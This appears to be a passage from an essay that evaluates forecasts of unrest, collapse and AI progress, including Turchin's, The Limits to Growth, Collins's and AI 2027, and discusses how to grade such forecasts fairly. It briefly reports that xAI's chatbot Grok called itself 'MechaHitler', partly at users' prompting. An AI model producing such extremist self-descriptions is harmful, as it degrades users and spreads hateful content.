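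The data come from an archive that counts political events in more than 200 countries. It defines an anti-government demonstration as a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people, and a riot as a violent demonstration or clash of more than 100. In the United States, both peaked in the late 1960s, fell and stayed low until 2010, and then rose about tenfold. The new wave was more peaceful than the old one, with five demonstrations for every riot. The pattern after 2010 was the same in Britain, where the previous peak had come in the early 1980s, with about two riots for every demonstration. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain.

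Turchin deserves credit for the direction of this forecast. Violent unrest had been falling for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so someone who extended the trend would have predicted more calm. Turchin and Korotayev contrast the forecast with psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 argument that violence was in long-term decline.

The main objection is that "instability" is too vague. Turchin didn't state how many riots would count as instability, or whether peaceful marches would count. The retrospective used measures chosen ten years later and left out purges, revolutions and major government crises, because these are too rare in mature democracies to show a trend. That is a fair statistical reason, but the excluded events are the ones closest to state failure. A count of demonstrations also treats a march by 100 people the same as one by a million.

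The sharp rise in the archive after 2010 may also be partly due to a change in how its compilers found events. Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive against a second database and found similar broad trends, but the comparison covers only 1920 to 2010, so it can't rule this out. Other evidence also points to more protest after 2010, so protest probably did increase, but the tenfold figure is less certain.

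Even a real increase doesn't show that the theory explains it. Unrest had peaked at different times in the five countries before, yet after 2010 it rose in all of them at nearly the same time. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps the 2008 financial crisis and the spending cuts that followed, or the spread of social media. The political stress index measures pressures within each country and leaves out influences from abroad. Also, only the United States had a full model when Turchin made the forecast. The British one appeared in 2017, and the other three countries had none.

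A much simpler method, adding 50 years to 1970, would also have predicted trouble in the United States around 2020. Turchin told TIME that the country had gone through turmoil about every 50 years between 1870 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev treat this 50-year cycle as a separate process and reject counting the years as a method. They may be right, but the forecast's success can't show that, because both methods lead to the same prediction.

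Events since 2018 fit a forecast of unrest. Millions of Americans joined protests after police killed George Floyd in May 2020, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress confirming an election result. Riots spread through English towns in the summer of 2024. But the American and British governments still collect taxes, provide services and control their territory. Turchin and Korotayev wrote that, in every case studied in detail, long peaceful periods had given way to phases marked by state breakdown and recurrent civil war. They estimated that violent periods typically last 10 to 15 years. If the present one began around 2010, it has lasted that long without state breakdown or recurrent civil war, which is some evidence against applying the historical pattern to rich democracies.

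### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, is probably the best-known forecast of collapse made with a computer. Their model, World3, links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, people use up the resources that are easiest to extract. Getting the rest takes more and more investment, so less is left to replace worn-out factories. Industry shrinks in the first half of the twenty-first century, farming and health care decline with it, and population falls some decades later.

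A table in *The Limits to Growth* showed how long oil would last if consumption kept growing: 20 years with no new discoveries, or 50 years if reserves turned out to be five times as large. Critics often claim that the book predicted the world would run out of oil by 1992, but it presented none of its runs as an exact prediction. It did forecast that growth would end within a century if nothing changed.

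In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared three decades of data with the model runs in The Limits to Growth and found that the standard run fitted well. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with newer data and four runs from a later version of the model. Two of them fitted best. In one, resources are twice as plentiful as in the standard run, and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, technology improves so quickly that growth stops and output declines somewhat, without a collapse.

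Her result shows why a good fit before the turning point can't confirm the collapse. The two runs stay close together for decades and separate only when growth ends. Suppose the data had a 90 per cent chance of matching the model this well whether a collapse was coming or technology was going to prevent it. The match would then leave the odds of collapse unchanged, because it multiplies them by 0.9/0.9, or 1. The data do count against runs that differed early on, such as one in which the world stabilised its population and industry from the start.

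In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and co-authors recalibrated World3 with recent data, and the model still produced a collapse. But they kept its structure, in which growth meets physical limits and society responds too late. Critics at the University of Sussex had objected in 1973 that the collapse depended on pessimistic assumptions about technology, and that steady improvement in finding resources and controlling pollution could postpone it. A good fit to data from the years of growth can't settle this dispute.

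The worked pathway has a similar problem until the mid-2030s, because a country that later recovers might look exactly like one that later fails.

### The end of capitalism

Marx and Engels set no firm deadline for labour-saving machines to cause the breakdown of capitalism, but in 1845 Engels expected a revolution in England to follow an economic crisis in 1852 or 1853. In the preface to an 1892 edition of his 1845 book, he admitted that youthful enthusiasm had led him to predict an imminent revolution and that many of his prophecies had been wrong, though he found it surprising that so many had come true.

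Marx and Engels were largely right about the first step of their mechanism, since machines did eliminate most of the manual jobs of the 1840s. The next step did not follow, as new kinds of work appeared, wages eventually rose, and workers bought much of what the machines produced. Collins explains that Marx and Engels had not foreseen the huge middle class of clerks, administrators and professionals. He adds that no socialist government came to power through the kind of economic crisis they described.

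This explanation fits the past well, but it raises a doubt about Collins's own forecast that computers will complete the displacement of workers that machines began. If Marx and Engels overlooked a class of future jobs, Collins may have overlooked another, and he admits that he could be wrong. His successful forecast about the Soviet Union lends this one little support, because it relied on military geography rather than the labour market.

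Collins also revised an old forecast by changing which work machines replace and moving the crisis to the twenty-first century. This is legitimate as long as the original forecast is still counted as wrong.

### AI forecasts and their grades

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors included many numerical predictions in *AI 2027* that they could check later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that AI advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario.

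The 65 per cent figure depends on how one averages the results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, so the authors reasonably averaged within each category first. Without that step, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent.

The preliminary estimate, reported in July 2026, was 75 per cent. The following month, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised it to 70–90 per cent. The update also dropped several old predictions from the calculation, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI had sped up. One of the dropped predictions was clearly too high. It expected AI to solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best system solved 74.5 per cent.

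AI Futures Project published the newest update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", on 10 November. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI. The title indicates a change in the forecast, not a new assessment of how accurate the old one was.

Their results for society and politics are worse than those for technology and business.

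| *AI 2027* forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company has annualised revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| It is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 |
| The public pays much more attention to AI | The chosen survey shows no increase |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| US share prices rise by 30 per cent in 2026 | Up about 7 per cent by 4 December |

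The AI Futures Project calls its forecast of public attention its "biggest predictive error", although it suspects that a better measure would have shown a rise. It may be right, but it probably would not have looked for another measure if the first had confirmed its forecast.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside assessment, checks 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. It rates 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 as totally correct, 5 of 10 for 2023, and 7 of 16 for 2024. Of all 35, 19 were totally correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. This is an impressive record for such specific claims, but the share rated totally correct fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024. A pathway to 2055 extends ten times as far ahead as these predictions.

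The errors in the 2021 scenario show the same difference between technology and society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected, while a predicted rise in AI propaganda failed to appear. Two scenarios by overlapping groups of authors can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to give the later steps of the worked pathway lower probabilities than the first, because how well AI performs affects step 1, while the other five depend on what governments, lenders and soldiers do.

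People have also expected too little of AI. In a survey about 2025, forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. But they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88 per cent by the end of the year, when the best was 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of such overestimates on benchmarks.

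Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy contained a much larger underestimate. According to a retrospective on her report, quoted in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so this assumption alone made the forecast wrong by a factor of about 65. She had said she was least sure of this number.

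### Why the record is hard to read

People remember the forecasts that came true. Suppose 100 writers each predict a different collapse within ten years, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one of them will be right is 87 per cent, and that writer will get the attention. Nobody has a full list of the forecasts of breakdown that sociologists made in 1980, so we can't tell whether Collins's forecast was one success among five attempts or 500.

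People also remember successful forecasts as more precise than they were. Turchin's forecast was about a decade, but in 2020 TIME presented it as a prediction about that year.

Simply counting how many forecasts came true would favor vague ones, even though they are less informative. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a statement is more likely to be true if it avoids details, but that working out a specific course of events is useful even when that exact course is unlikely. A forecast of "growing instability" would almost certainly have counted as correct in any decade with large protests, whereas *AI 2027* makes dozens of claims that could turn out to be wrong.

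Forecasters often grade their own forecasts. Turchin made the 2010 forecast and helped to judge it, with a co-author whom Turchin (2020) describes as another structural-demographic theorist. Self-grading can still be honest. The political demographer Cincotta (2021) reviewed his own 2007 forecasts of democracy for the decade to 2020 and concluded that they had done "surprisingly well" but had predicted too much liberalisation. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has kept its misses on a public list. Of its 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial successes count as half.

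An outside judge still has to decide which predictions to count, and that choice affects the score. *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The remaining 22 are only beginning to show results or are not yet testable. The same verdicts give the scenario a score of 26 per cent if only confirmed predictions count, 51 per cent if those ahead of schedule or on track also count, and 87 per cent if the 22 open predictions are then excluded from the total.

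Some predictions are hard to grade even when carefully defined. *AI 2027* forecast that chatbots would behave less outrageously in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024, unless users encouraged them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this behaviour but not all of it, and the authors couldn't decide whether it counted against the forecast.

### What a fair test would need

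A fair test starts with a complete, dated list of forecasts, including any that proved wrong. Each forecast needs a deadline, a threshold and a probability. Someone with no stake in the result should grade them under rules fixed beforehand. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of another AI forecast, partly meets this standard by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

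The forecasts also have to be more accurate than a simple alternative. For unrest in the United States, that could be the 50-year rule, and for state failure it could be the base rate for similar countries. A forecaster who predicts that nothing will happen in rich democracies will nearly always be right, so forecasts should be scored on whether they give higher probabilities where trouble occurs and lower ones where it doesn't. Models need retesting too, since the Goldstone model became less accurate in later years.

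A forecast's mechanism should be tested separately from the outcome it predicts. Collins's theory would have faced a harder test if he had also named empires that were not overextended and predicted that they would survive. For AI, a forecaster could name countries that rely heavily on wage taxes and import their AI, and predict that revenue will fall further there than in countries with equal job losses but broader taxes. If revenue fell equally in both groups, the explanation would be wrong even if one of the countries later failed.

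Finally, the test needs enough cases. Suppose one forecaster gives a rich democracy a 15 per cent chance of failing within 30 years and another gives it 1.7 per cent. If the country survives, the odds that the second forecaster is right rise by a factor of only 1.16 (0.983/0.85). If they make the same forecasts for 20 countries and all survive, the factor is about 18. This assumes that the countries' outcomes are independent, and the test would still take 30 years. A test of whether lost jobs reduce revenue could use the same 20 countries and produce its first results in the 2030s.
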